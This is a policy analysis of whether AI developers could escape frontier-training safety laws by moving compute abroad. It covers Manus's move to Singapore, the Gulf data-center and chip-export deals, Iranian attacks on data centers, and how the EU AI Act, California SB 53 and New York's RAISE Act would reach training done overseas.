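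Japan and Singapore have laws that would suit a developer trying to avoid copyright limits on training. Since 2019, Japan has generally allowed people to copy works for data analysis without permission, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the works. Singapore adopted a similar exception in 2021 for material the user can lawfully access. Neither country has become a center of frontier training. Most of it still happens in the United States, where developers argue in court that training is fair use. Chinese companies have rented computing capacity in Singapore and nearby countries, but Yicai Global and Garcia Herrero attribute this to access to chips and local demand, not copyright.

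Money probably explains much of the difference. A developer can often settle a copyright dispute by paying for a license or damages, just as most American manufacturers paid for pollution controls and stayed where they were. A Chinese developer could not pay to be exempted from the chip controls.

### Manus moves to Singapore

In March 2025 a Chinese startup called Butterfly Effect, with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. In May the American investor Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company. Butterfly Effect then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and reincorporated in Singapore, which allowed it to avoid American limits on investment in Chinese AI firms, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026).

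The move worked well at first. Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought Manus in late December 2025 for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities soon opened an investigation, and in spring 2026 they blocked the deal on national security grounds, as *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, ordered Meta to undo the purchase. Meta said the deal had "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

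Meta complied anyway. By June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). The startup's original investors were planning to buy it back for $2 billion, according to *Meta faces $2 billion buyback as China orders reversal* (Mullick, 2026). On August 11 Manus told users that it would become independent again and delete some of the data they had created since the sale.

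The founders were back in control by September 1, but it was still unclear who would own the company. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions discussions about making Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, the biggest shareholder. Manus, which had left China to become acceptable to American investors, might therefore end up with a Chinese company as its main owner.

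Manus moved its legal seat and some of its staff. No training run moved, and Manus had built its agent largely on other companies' models. The new address let it escape an American rule that depended on whether a company was Chinese, but the Chinese government still reversed its sale to an American buyer, even though Manus was by then a Singaporean company. That was a stronger response than the letter the FDA sent Zhang.

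### How a safety limit would differ

Developers use foreign compute when a rule makes it worthwhile, and Chinese companies have done so on a large scale. None of the rules they avoided was a safety limit on training. American chip controls made good chips scarce in China but did not forbid Chinese developers to train any particular model there. They could still train at home on worse hardware, and many did so while also using compute abroad. A developer whose home country banned a model outright would have a stronger reason to leave, because it could not build the model there at all.

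An American developer that trained a banned model in Malaysia would also be defying its own government, which has power over its offices, staff and bank accounts. In that respect it would be more like Manus than Moonshot. Chinese developers that trained abroad were avoiding a foreign government's rule, and their home government had little reason to stop them, although it also wanted them to rely less on American chips. Garcia Herrero found that Chinese banks even pledged $18.9 billion toward a ByteDance loan that was reportedly for data centers in Southeast Asia.

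The US government may also discourage its companies from building abroad for reasons unrelated to safety. President Trump said on November 20, 2026, that he would impose a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers overseas, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump says US to penalize firms building data centers abroad* (2026). The stated aim is to help American AI companies compete with China. If the tax applied only to companies that build, an American developer could still rent data centers from foreign owners, as the Chinese developers did.

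## What do the Gulf data-center deals show?

The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar plan to host AI data centers that could rival the largest American ones, and American companies would operate or use much of the capacity. If the plans succeed, a developer could find enough computing power for a frontier training run outside the United States without building its own data center. But all three countries need chips whose export the US government controls, and the government has attached conditions to them.

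### Why companies look to the Gulf

The Gulf's main attraction is electricity. A large American site needs a grid connection, and often new power plants or transmission lines that take much longer to build than the data center. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026), from AGSI, a Washington research institute on the Arab Gulf states, cites an International Energy Agency estimate that grid constraints could delay around 20% of planned data centers. Equipment is another bottleneck. Imports met 71% of American demand for large power transformers in 2023, and new White House restrictions on foreign grid components could lengthen the wait for transformers. OpenAI alone has announced plans for at least 20 gigawatts of AI systems, twenty times the planned size of Stargate UAE.

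Gulf governments offer cheap energy, fast permits and plenty of money. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that Gulf states have invested sovereign wealth (state savings) in AI infrastructure. That gives them an advantage over regions with less capital, because several frontier developers rely on private investors. According to Lee's *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (2026), OpenAI has signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and government services, and regional funds were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

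The Gulf's advantage in electricity is easy to overstate. Brookings says the United States still gets power to new data centers faster than almost any other country. Zanon (2026) writes in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the campus planned for Abu Dhabi could eventually use a quarter as much power as the Emirates use now.

Many Americans don't want data centers near their homes. AGSI cites a recent Gallup poll in which 70% opposed building AI data centers in their area. A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in June and July 2026 found that local opposition had risen from 49% to 61% in four months. Nearly 70% of Democrats were opposed, compared with 54% of Republicans and 53% of independents, as were 70% of people under 30.

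This has begun to affect the law. Brookings reports that some counties already have moratoriums on new data centers and that bipartisan bills for statewide ones are advancing. According to Daly and Cooper (2026), in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, anger over data centers and electricity prices helped elect a wave of Democrats in the November midterms who had promised to clamp down. But Congress may make building easier. On November 19 the Senate passed a bipartisan bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, and the bill now goes to the House.

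No company appears to have named AI safety rules as its reason for going to the Gulf. The pressures on American sites that Brookings discusses concern electricity, permits, supplies, labor and local politics. But this is weak evidence about how companies would respond to strict safety rules, because the United States has no ban on frontier training for them to escape.

The closest parallel to the medical cases so far is a local moratorium on data-center construction. A company that built in Abu Dhabi because an American county had forbidden its data center would be practicing regulatory arbitrage, but the rule it avoided would govern land use rather than AI training, and it could also avoid that rule by building in the next county.

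### What the governments agreed

The largest project was to be a 10-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of data centers. President Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended its unveiling on May 15, 2025. G42 would build the campus and operate it with American companies. Stargate UAE is its first gigawatt.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) states that the computing capacity is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft. The two governments also promised to strengthen checks on customers' identities.

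In return, the Emirates agreed to cut their AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centers, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Stargate is a joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

The governments presented the campus mainly as a place for inference, though nobody ruled out training there. In their announcement, they stressed that nearly half of the world's people live within 2,000 miles of the Emirates, so American companies could answer those people's queries quickly. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said Stargate UAE could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models.

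Saudi Arabia is relying on Humain, which is backed by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund and plans more than 6 gigawatts of data centers. In September 2026 Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 66 megawatts, or roughly 1% of the plan. Humain can presumably borrow against the money it raises, but it will need many more rounds of this size.

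In the last of the deals, on November 23, 2026, the US government agreed to authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centers in Qatar that American companies operate. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the deal sets security requirements for physical and remote access and requires customer checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance.

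The Qatari deal is measured in chips, and today's advanced chips are much more powerful than H100s. One Nvidia Blackwell chip is equivalent to about two and a half H100s. If all 300,000 chips were Blackwells, they would equal about 750,000 H100s, half the current capacity of Colossus 2. QAI's share alone would equal about 250,000 H100s, enough to repeat the Grok 4 training run in around 40 days if QAI put all the chips in one place.

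### What is running today

Very little of what the governments announced is known to be in operation:

| Project | Announced | Latest known progress |
|---|---|---|
| UAE-US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | 5 gigawatts | Construction under way on the first gigawatt |
| Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt | 1 gigawatt | Nothing running on November 18, 2026; first 200 megawatts due in December |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | More than 6 gigawatts | Seeking an initial $2.5 billion in September 2026 |
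| Qatar | Up to 300,000 chips | Exports agreed on November 23, 2026 |

The December date for Stargate UAE rests on indirect evidence. Builders began clearing land for two buildings in June 2025, and both were partly complete in the latest satellite image, from November 2025. To estimate when they would open, Epoch AI compared them with a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate. The Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind it but were going up faster. The Ajman data center is more than a year late and is due in December 2026.

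Probably nobody has trained a frontier model in the Gulf yet. Stargate UAE had no working capacity in mid-November, so no run can have finished there. At another site in the region, a run as large as Grok 4's would have needed 100,000 H100s for over three months. Developers may well have trained smaller models in older Gulf data centers.

The rest of Stargate UAE depends on how quickly chips arrive. According to Epoch AI, reported export agreements suggest that G42, Oracle or both can acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. If these were Blackwells, they would provide about 250,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly the projected capacity of the first phase. At that rate, the full site of about 2 million H100-equivalents would take eight years to fill. Epoch AI projects that the site will reach full capacity in January 2028, which would require much better chips, more generous export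 permission, or both.

### The July 2026 rule for the Emirates

On July 10, 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security moved the Emirates into a group of countries that face fewer export restrictions. The bureau does not currently enforce its license requirement for AI chips in most of those countries, so the move alone would have let almost any buyer obtain the chips in the Emirates without a license.

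The bureau prevented that with a special exception. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, the official text of the rule, keeps the license requirement for the Emirates and then lifts it for a list of recipients:

- Emirati government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense. State-owned companies and government contractors do not qualify.
- G42 and Core42, two Emirati AI companies, until April 6, 2027.
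- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries.

A shipment is exempt from licensing only if the company receiving the chips and every end user are on the list. Anthropic, the third-largest user of compute among AI developers at the end of 2025, is not on it. A company that wants to be added must ask the bureau. The commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser.

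G42 and Core42 must become American companies by April 6, 2027, or apply for approval again, because their exemption expires automatically on that date unless the bureau gives notice otherwise. The rule does not specify what becoming an American company would require. This is awkward for G42 because it is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirates' national security adviser and the president's brother. Five days after the rule took effect, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors. Selling a minority stake might not be enough to make G42 an American company.

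G42 would be changing nationality to satisfy a strict government, roughly the reverse of a shipowner registering in Liberia to escape one.

The July rule took effect the day it was announced, without a public comment period, because the law exempts such rules from the usual procedure. The bureau could presumably end a company's exemption just as quickly by removing the company from the list. That would stop new shipments to the company but would not bring back chips already in Abu Dhabi.

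Washington has less control over what the recipients do with their chips. The rule does not limit how many they may buy, restrict which models they may train, or set testing requirements for those models. It leaves other end-use controls in place, so G42 would probably still need a license to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. But if OpenAI wanted to train a model in Abu Dhabi that many experts considered dangerous, the rule would not stop it.

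Another gap is that the rule gives the host government more secure access to chips than it gives the country's leading AI company. The exemption for government agencies has no expiry date and does not require them to become American entities, so an Emirati ministry could buy chips for its own large cluster without a license. However, it could not simply hand them to a state-owned company or a contractor outside the list, and frontier training would take expertise that ministries rarely have.

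### What the Emirates gained by being useful

The bureau's reasons for the better treatment included Emirati support in Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against Iran, and the Emirates' investment in the United States, which the bureau put at more than $1 trillion. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) adds that the Emirates reaffirmed a promise to match their AI spending at home with investment in American AI infrastructure. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also connects the decision with the Emirates' growing role in American strategy toward Iran.

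A host country that helps the United States with a war can evidently get better terms for chips. If the American government tried to enforce a safety rule by stopping a training run in Abu Dhabi, it would have to weigh this against military cooperation, investment and trade. Panama's stem-cell clinics had nothing comparable to offer a foreign government.

The decision also raised questions about private interests. In the rule, the bureau states that it intends to look favorably on license applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency from a company linked to the Trump family, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the decision and called for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to testify about the rule and possible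 national security risks. MGX's financial link to the company gives some reason to doubt that security alone will decide who receives chips, though it does not prove that the investment influenced the rule.

### The war reaches the data centers

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers, two in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli airstrikes. Amazon confirmed structural damage and interrupted power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage, according to Brookings. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. In September, Reuters found that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still not back to normal.

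In April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video with a map of its supposed location and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran targeted during the war. A data center's size makes it easier for both regulators and enemies to find.

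Six people told Reuters that the Emirates were quietly changing their plans for the campus. The first gigawatt should go ahead with some added protection, but most of the rest will probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were considering underground sites, facilities inside mountains for the most sensitive data, missile and drone interceptors, and electronic jamming. Reuters could not establish how much the changes would cost or how long they would delay the project. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

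Spreading 4 gigawatts of computers across several sites would make it harder to use all of them in one training run, but the first gigawatt in the Emirates would alone be enough for a run at today's frontier. In an attack, a developer could lose billions of dollars in hardware and months of work, but probably not the model, since developers normally save copies of the weights during training and can keep some elsewhere.

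Daniel Benaim, a former US official who worked on the region, told Reuters that the war was an "economic earthquake" for Gulf states that had marketed themselves as safe havens. They have kept building so far. Al-Eqtisadiah reported that work in Abu Dhabi continued after the companies took steps to protect their workers at the height of the war, and that Humain said it was on schedule. The permissive states in the medical cases were mostly cheap and peaceful to visit, but a developer choosing the Gulf has to consider insurance, air defense and the chance of another war.

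### A tax threat, then a deal with Qatar

American policy is another risk. On November 20, 2026, Trump first said that he would not allow American companies to build data centers abroad, then threatened to tax those that do. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Trump had not yet discussed the idea with his officials. He did not explain which companies would pay, how much or when.

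Trump's only example was a planned data center in Finland, which he said would not go ahead. He did not name the company. Stan (2026) noted in *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* that in September Google had announced €13 billion of investment in four Finnish sites. The White House repeated the remarks in a summary of the press conference, but none of its releases that day set out a policy.

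The deal with Qatar came three days later and allows up to 200,000 chips for the same kind of site that Trump had threatened to tax. On November 30, Nvidia said its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030, according to Dow Jones' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). No order imposing the tax appears to have followed by early December.

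Trump may have meant the threat as pressure on companies to build more at home, or his officials may have continued with a deal they had already negotiated. Either way, companies can't ignore it. *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026), in the Middle Eastern business publication MEED, describes the threat as an added policy risk for $153 billion of planned projects in the region. A large site started today will open in about two years and then need several more years to earn back its cost. A tax at any point in that period could turn a good investment into a bad one.

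A tax on data-center builders might spare OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, where G42 is building the campus, but not an American cloud company that built its own in Qatar. The government could also exempt companies that built in countries that had signed deals, while taxing those that built in Finland.

### Does the host gain leverage?

On one reading, the deals show that developers can place frontier-scale computing in a permissive state within a few years. Stargate UAE would reach a full gigawatt in January 2028, about two and a half years after land clearing began. It would then have more capacity than OpenAI was using in total at the end of 2025. The Emirates have no obvious reason to forbid a training run that another country had banned, especially if the developer were a valued tenant.

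Brookings makes the most careful argument that a host could gain leverage. A large training cluster is expensive and slow to replace, so American developers who came to depend on clusters in another country could not leave quickly, and its government could make demands during a diplomatic dispute. Local laws might let that government force a company to hand over data or change its operations. The United States might also have to take on new military commitments to protect the sites.

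Brookings compares this with the world's dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips, though it considers such extreme concentration unlikely for data centers. In its view, the risks depend on who operates a site and what the site is used for, and none of them necessarily makes foreign hosting unacceptable. Google's charitable arm funded the research, and Google is on the list of approved recipients in the Emirates, but the paper's warnings hardly serve Google's interest in building abroad.

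The other reading is that frontier-scale computing goes only where Washington allows it, and on Washington's terms. The Commerce Department defends the Qatari deal this way, arguing that it secures America's lead in AI while strict security requirements protect the chips. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, has argued that the July rule will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Both have an obvious interest in the deals, but much of the evidence supports them. American companies will operate the sites that hold two-thirds of Qatar's chips, the Emirates had to give up their AI ties with China, and G42 may have to become American to keep its exemption.

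Washington clearly has the stronger position for now, mainly because most of the chips have not arrived. Its advantage should shrink as they arrive, since threatening to withhold future chips does little to stop a training run on hardware the host country already has. By 2028 the Emirates could have enough hardware for many such runs.

How strict the terms are also depends on what the US government wants. It could enforce a safety limit in the Emirates by dropping a developer from the list or refusing its next shipment, but the current terms are aimed at China.

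The first test of whether Washington can enforce its conditions comes on April 6, 2027. It will have enforced them if G42 comes under American ownership or loses its exemption for refusing. If the bureau extends the exemption while Sheikh Tahnoon keeps control, the host country will have shown that it can negotiate its way out of them. An extension of a few months would be weaker evidence, since changing the ownership of such a large company takes time.

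How the sites are used will also matter. If Stargate UAE mostly answers queries for nearby users, the Emirates will have some commercial importance but little influence over the next frontier model. They would have much more influence if OpenAI trained its best model there and had no American site free to do the same work. Evidence of how the site is used would have to come from the developer, the operator or officials with access to its records, because satellite images cannot show it.

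The clearest evidence would come from an open dispute in which Washington asked the Emirates to remove a tenant or stop a training run, and they refused. If the run stopped anyway because the developer feared losing its American business, or because the operator feared losing its chip supply, the second reading would be largely right. If the developer finished the model and Washington kept sending chips to protect its alliance, the Emirates would have the leverage Brookings describes. No such dispute has become public, and none is likely while both governments want the same data centers built.

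## Would training abroad free a developer from safety law at home?

An American developer that trains a model in Abu Dhabi is outside American territory but not necessarily outside American law. It depends on what the law attaches to. A legislature has at least four choices:

- The place of the act. A ban on training certain models on American soil would not apply to a run in Abu Dhabi.
- The company or citizen. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act punishes American companies for bribing foreign officials anywhere in the world.
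- The sale of the product. California forbids the sale of pork from the offspring of tightly confined sows, although nearly all the farms are in other states. The US Supreme Court upheld that law in 2023.
- The supplier of equipment. The American controls on AI chips work this way.

Whether training abroad would free a developer from safety law at home depends on what the law covers. If it covers only training done in the country, the developer can escape it by leasing a data center abroad. If it covers American companies wherever they train, the developer would have to become a foreign company, as Manus did when it left China for Singapore. A large American developer would have many more shareholders, contracts and staff to move, and it would lose its easier access to chips. If the law covers sales, the developer would have to give up the customers it protects, and if it covers suppliers,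 the developer would have to find chips that the law doesn't reach.

International law allows a state to regulate conduct that happens on its territory or has substantial effects there, as well as the conduct of its own people and companies abroad, according to *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026).

A government can regulate training abroad through the nationality of the data center's operator as well as the developer's. Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 existing and planned data-center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which made up 48% of the total investment value. Among projects described as being for AI, the American share was 56% by value. Washington could order those companies to keep records of large training runs or to refuse a customer. The figures are rough, because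 the researchers could not identify any operator for 36% of the total value and stopped collecting data in 2024, before the Gulf deals. Legal authority over an operator also doesn't guarantee control of a data center abroad. If Washington told an American operator in Abu Dhabi to stop a run and the Emirates told it to continue, the company would have to disobey one of them.

### Medical laws that follow citizens

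Most medical bans apply only within the country that passed them, as the American clause on modified embryos did, but one Italian ban now also covers citizens abroad. Italy banned surrogacy, in which a woman carries a child for someone else, in 2004, and some couples went abroad for it. In October 2024 parliament extended the ban to citizens who use a surrogate in another country, even one where surrogacy is legal. The penalties go up to two years in prison and a fine of €1 million. The law is too new to have much of an enforcement record, and prosecutors will often need evidence from foreign clinics that broke no local law.

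Older laws that apply to residents' conduct abroad suggest that enforcement will be weak. New South Wales, Queensland and the Australian Capital Territory have for years made it a crime for residents to pay for surrogacy abroad. Many Australians have done so anyway. Judges have occasionally referred parents to prosecutors, but there have been almost no prosecutions, partly because punishing the parents would also hurt the child.

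Germany's 2002 act on embryonic stem cells put German researchers at risk of prosecution for joining projects abroad. In 2008 parliament limited the criminal penalties to work done in Germany.

An AI developer would be much easier to pursue than a couple returning home with a baby born through surrogacy abroad. Any of the developer's thousands of employees might report a forbidden training run, and fining the company would not harm a newborn. The weak enforcement of surrogacy laws is therefore a poor guide to how well a government could enforce a training ban against its own companies.

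### The European Union

The EU's AI Act mainly regulates AI sold in the EU, regardless of where it was trained. Article 2 applies the Act to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, whether or not the provider is based in the EU. If OpenAI trained a model in Abu Dhabi and sold access to it in France, the Act would cover the model just as if OpenAI had trained it in Texas.

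Providers of these models must document them and have a policy for respecting EU copyright law. The Act adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Providers of those models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will.

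A frontier training run passes that threshold quickly. If each chip in the first phase of Stargate UAE ran at a third of an H100's rated speed, the site would perform 10^25 operations in under two days and 10^26 in about two weeks.

Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin fining these providers in August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with revenue of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion, about three times the estimated cost of the Grok 4 run. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in Europe or order its withdrawal, but it cannot stop a training run in the Emirates.

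### California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) mostly regulates developers. It defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", and a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Neither definition mentions a location, so a San Francisco company that trained such a model in Abu Dhabi would still be a frontier developer. The word "initiated" would probably also cover a parent company that told a foreign subsidiary to train the model.

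Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. They must also send that office regular summaries of their risk assessments for models they use only internally.

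California courts generally presume that the state's laws do not cover conduct that takes place entirely elsewhere. This presumption would not much help a San Francisco company that trained abroad, because any failure to publish or report would occur at its headquarters. It might help a developer with no offices or customers in California. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* notes that California's law may apply beyond the state, whereas New York's covers only activities within New York.

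New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operated in whole or in part in New York State", according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the scope in nearly the same words. A model trained in Abu Dhabi would be covered if the company offered it to New Yorkers, and probably also if engineers in Manhattan had done some of the development.

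New York is preparing to enforce the law. Large developers must register by January 1 and report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

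Neither state bans training a model, and California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, about 0.2% of the cost of the Grok 4 run. A company that cared only about money would pay the fine rather than build a data center abroad to avoid it.

### Congress and preemption

Congress has not passed a safety law for frontier training. A federal law could override, or preempt, state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). President Trump had earlier signed an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation, but such an order cannot repeal a state law. Democrats take control of both houses in January, and Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill, according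 to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. The president would still have to sign it.

Federal preemption of state AI laws could make moving training abroad more attractive than it is now. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and American courts presume that federal statutes apply only within the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. If Congress replaced the state laws with a stricter federal law that did not mention training abroad, a San Francisco developer could avoid the federal law by training in Abu Dhabi, and might no longer have to report the model to California.

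This table shows how the current laws would treat a run in Abu Dhabi by a large developer based in San Francisco:

| Law | If it sells the model in that market | If it uses the model only internally |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered | Largely outside the Act |
| California SB 53 | Covered | Covered, with risk summaries and incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Covered | Covered only if some of the development or operation happens in New York |
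| Federal safety law | None in force | None in force |

### Markets too large to leave

Laws about sales reach developers wherever they are because few companies want to lose a large market. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The company had no operations there to move, but it wanted to keep its Italian users, so it changed its privacy notices and controls and restored the service within about a month.

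A company can also withhold a product. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming models that handle images as well as text in the EU, because it found the rules there unpredictable. The rules left Europeans without the models but did not stop Meta from training them in the United States.

If each large market writes its own rules, developers have to follow several sets at once. Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that governments and companies will have to trade off this fragmentation against the risk of regulatory arbitrage, and that like-minded countries may form clubs with common rules as a result. A club of the largest markets would leave a developer with few customers outside it, but would have little power over a developer that didn't need to sell its model.

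The main gap in using market access to control developers is that a developer can train a powerful model and use it only to do research and write code for its next model. The developer could then sell a later, safer model that complied with every rule. This use of AI in development is already valuable. In November 2026 the evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

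The AI Act gives little guidance on models used only internally. Its explanatory text excludes a model used purely for internal processes if the model is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A regulator could argue that a model that helps build next year's product is "essential" to that product, but the text does not settle the matter. SB 53 covers internal use more clearly, though it mainly requires the developer to report the risks.

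Controls on market access may be weakest for AI models that developers keep for internal use, which is the case that worries safety researchers most. A developer can profit a great deal from such a model without offering it to customers, whereas a clinic must sell a procedure to profit from it.

### Threats to leave

In May 2023, while the EU was still drafting the AI Act, Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI stayed, opened several European offices and in July 2025 agreed to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Altman's threat was about selling in Europe, and because OpenAI trained its main models in the United States, leaving Europe would not have moved any frontier training.

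The warnings in California bore more directly on training. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. From 2027, one version of the bill would have covered models whose training compute cost more than $100 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. In August 2024, OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, answered that leaving would not help, because it applied to any company doing business in California.

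Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so nobody found out who was right. A later California Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as much narrower and "very light-touch". SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco.

Companies sometimes move their legal seat over a law they dislike. Elon Musk, who also owns an AI company, moved the headquarters of SpaceX and X from California to Texas after announcing the plan in July 2024. He blamed a state law on schools and pupils' gender identity. The move was not a reaction to AI safety rules, and in August 2024 Musk endorsed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill.

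These cases suggest discounting threats to leave, especially when a company makes them while lobbying against a bill. They don't show how developers would react to a strict rule, because the EU and California ended up with requirements that a rich company can meet at modest cost.

### A rule worth escaping

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed rules that could cost developers much more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. He opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

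The first three would probably not drive anyone abroad. Tests and evaluators cost little compared with a training run, although a company might dislike sharing its secrets.

Another part of the plan would let the government block a training run. Amodei writes that the government should be able to stop both commercial releases and internal training or use that present "an unacceptable risk to the public" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Parekh describes the combined proposals as close to a license to train. A developer whose run was blocked could not pay a fine and continue. It would have chips, staff and a finished design, and a rival might be training a similar model elsewhere, so renting a foreign data center for two or three months could look worthwhile.

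Amodei would require better safety and security for more capable models, so a blocked developer could still improve its safeguards and apply again. The embryo-editing startups did not have that option, because the FDA could not accept an application however good their evidence was.

Lifland would prefer a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Regulators could apply a cap without judging whether a model is safe, which is currently difficult. But a developer at its cap could not get more compute by making its models safer, so it would have a stronger reason to use chips abroad if the law did not count them.

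The speed limit would require a developer that finished a significantly more capable model to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to help build later ones. Doing the next training run abroad would not avoid this rule, because the rule concerns how the company does its research. To avoid it, the company would have to use the new model for research somewhere outside the law's reach. That could be easy if the law applied based on where the chips were, because engineers in San Francisco could send their questions to a copy of the model in Abu Dhabi and get answers as quickly as before. A law that bound the company would cover those engineers wherever the chips were.

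For a single model, waiting is quicker than building a site abroad, but the delays add up over several models. A developer that made three such models in a year would be unable to use its best model for research for 180 to 270 days of that year. Lifland estimates that a wait of this length, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. The estimate is very uncertain, but two months could matter a lot to a company that believes it is in a close race.

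Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of only 14 days, which The Straits Times attributes partly to investor pressure to keep up with competitors. If a supporter of the rule thinks waiting 60 days alone would hurt its business too much, a less willing company would presumably spend money to avoid the rule. A company can escape a voluntary wait without going abroad by changing its own policy.

Amodei describes several of the proposed duties as duties of AI companies, which suggests that the law would apply to them abroad. The proposal is only an outline, though, so Congress would need to state explicitly that the law covers training and internal use in other countries, including by subsidiaries and on rented chips.

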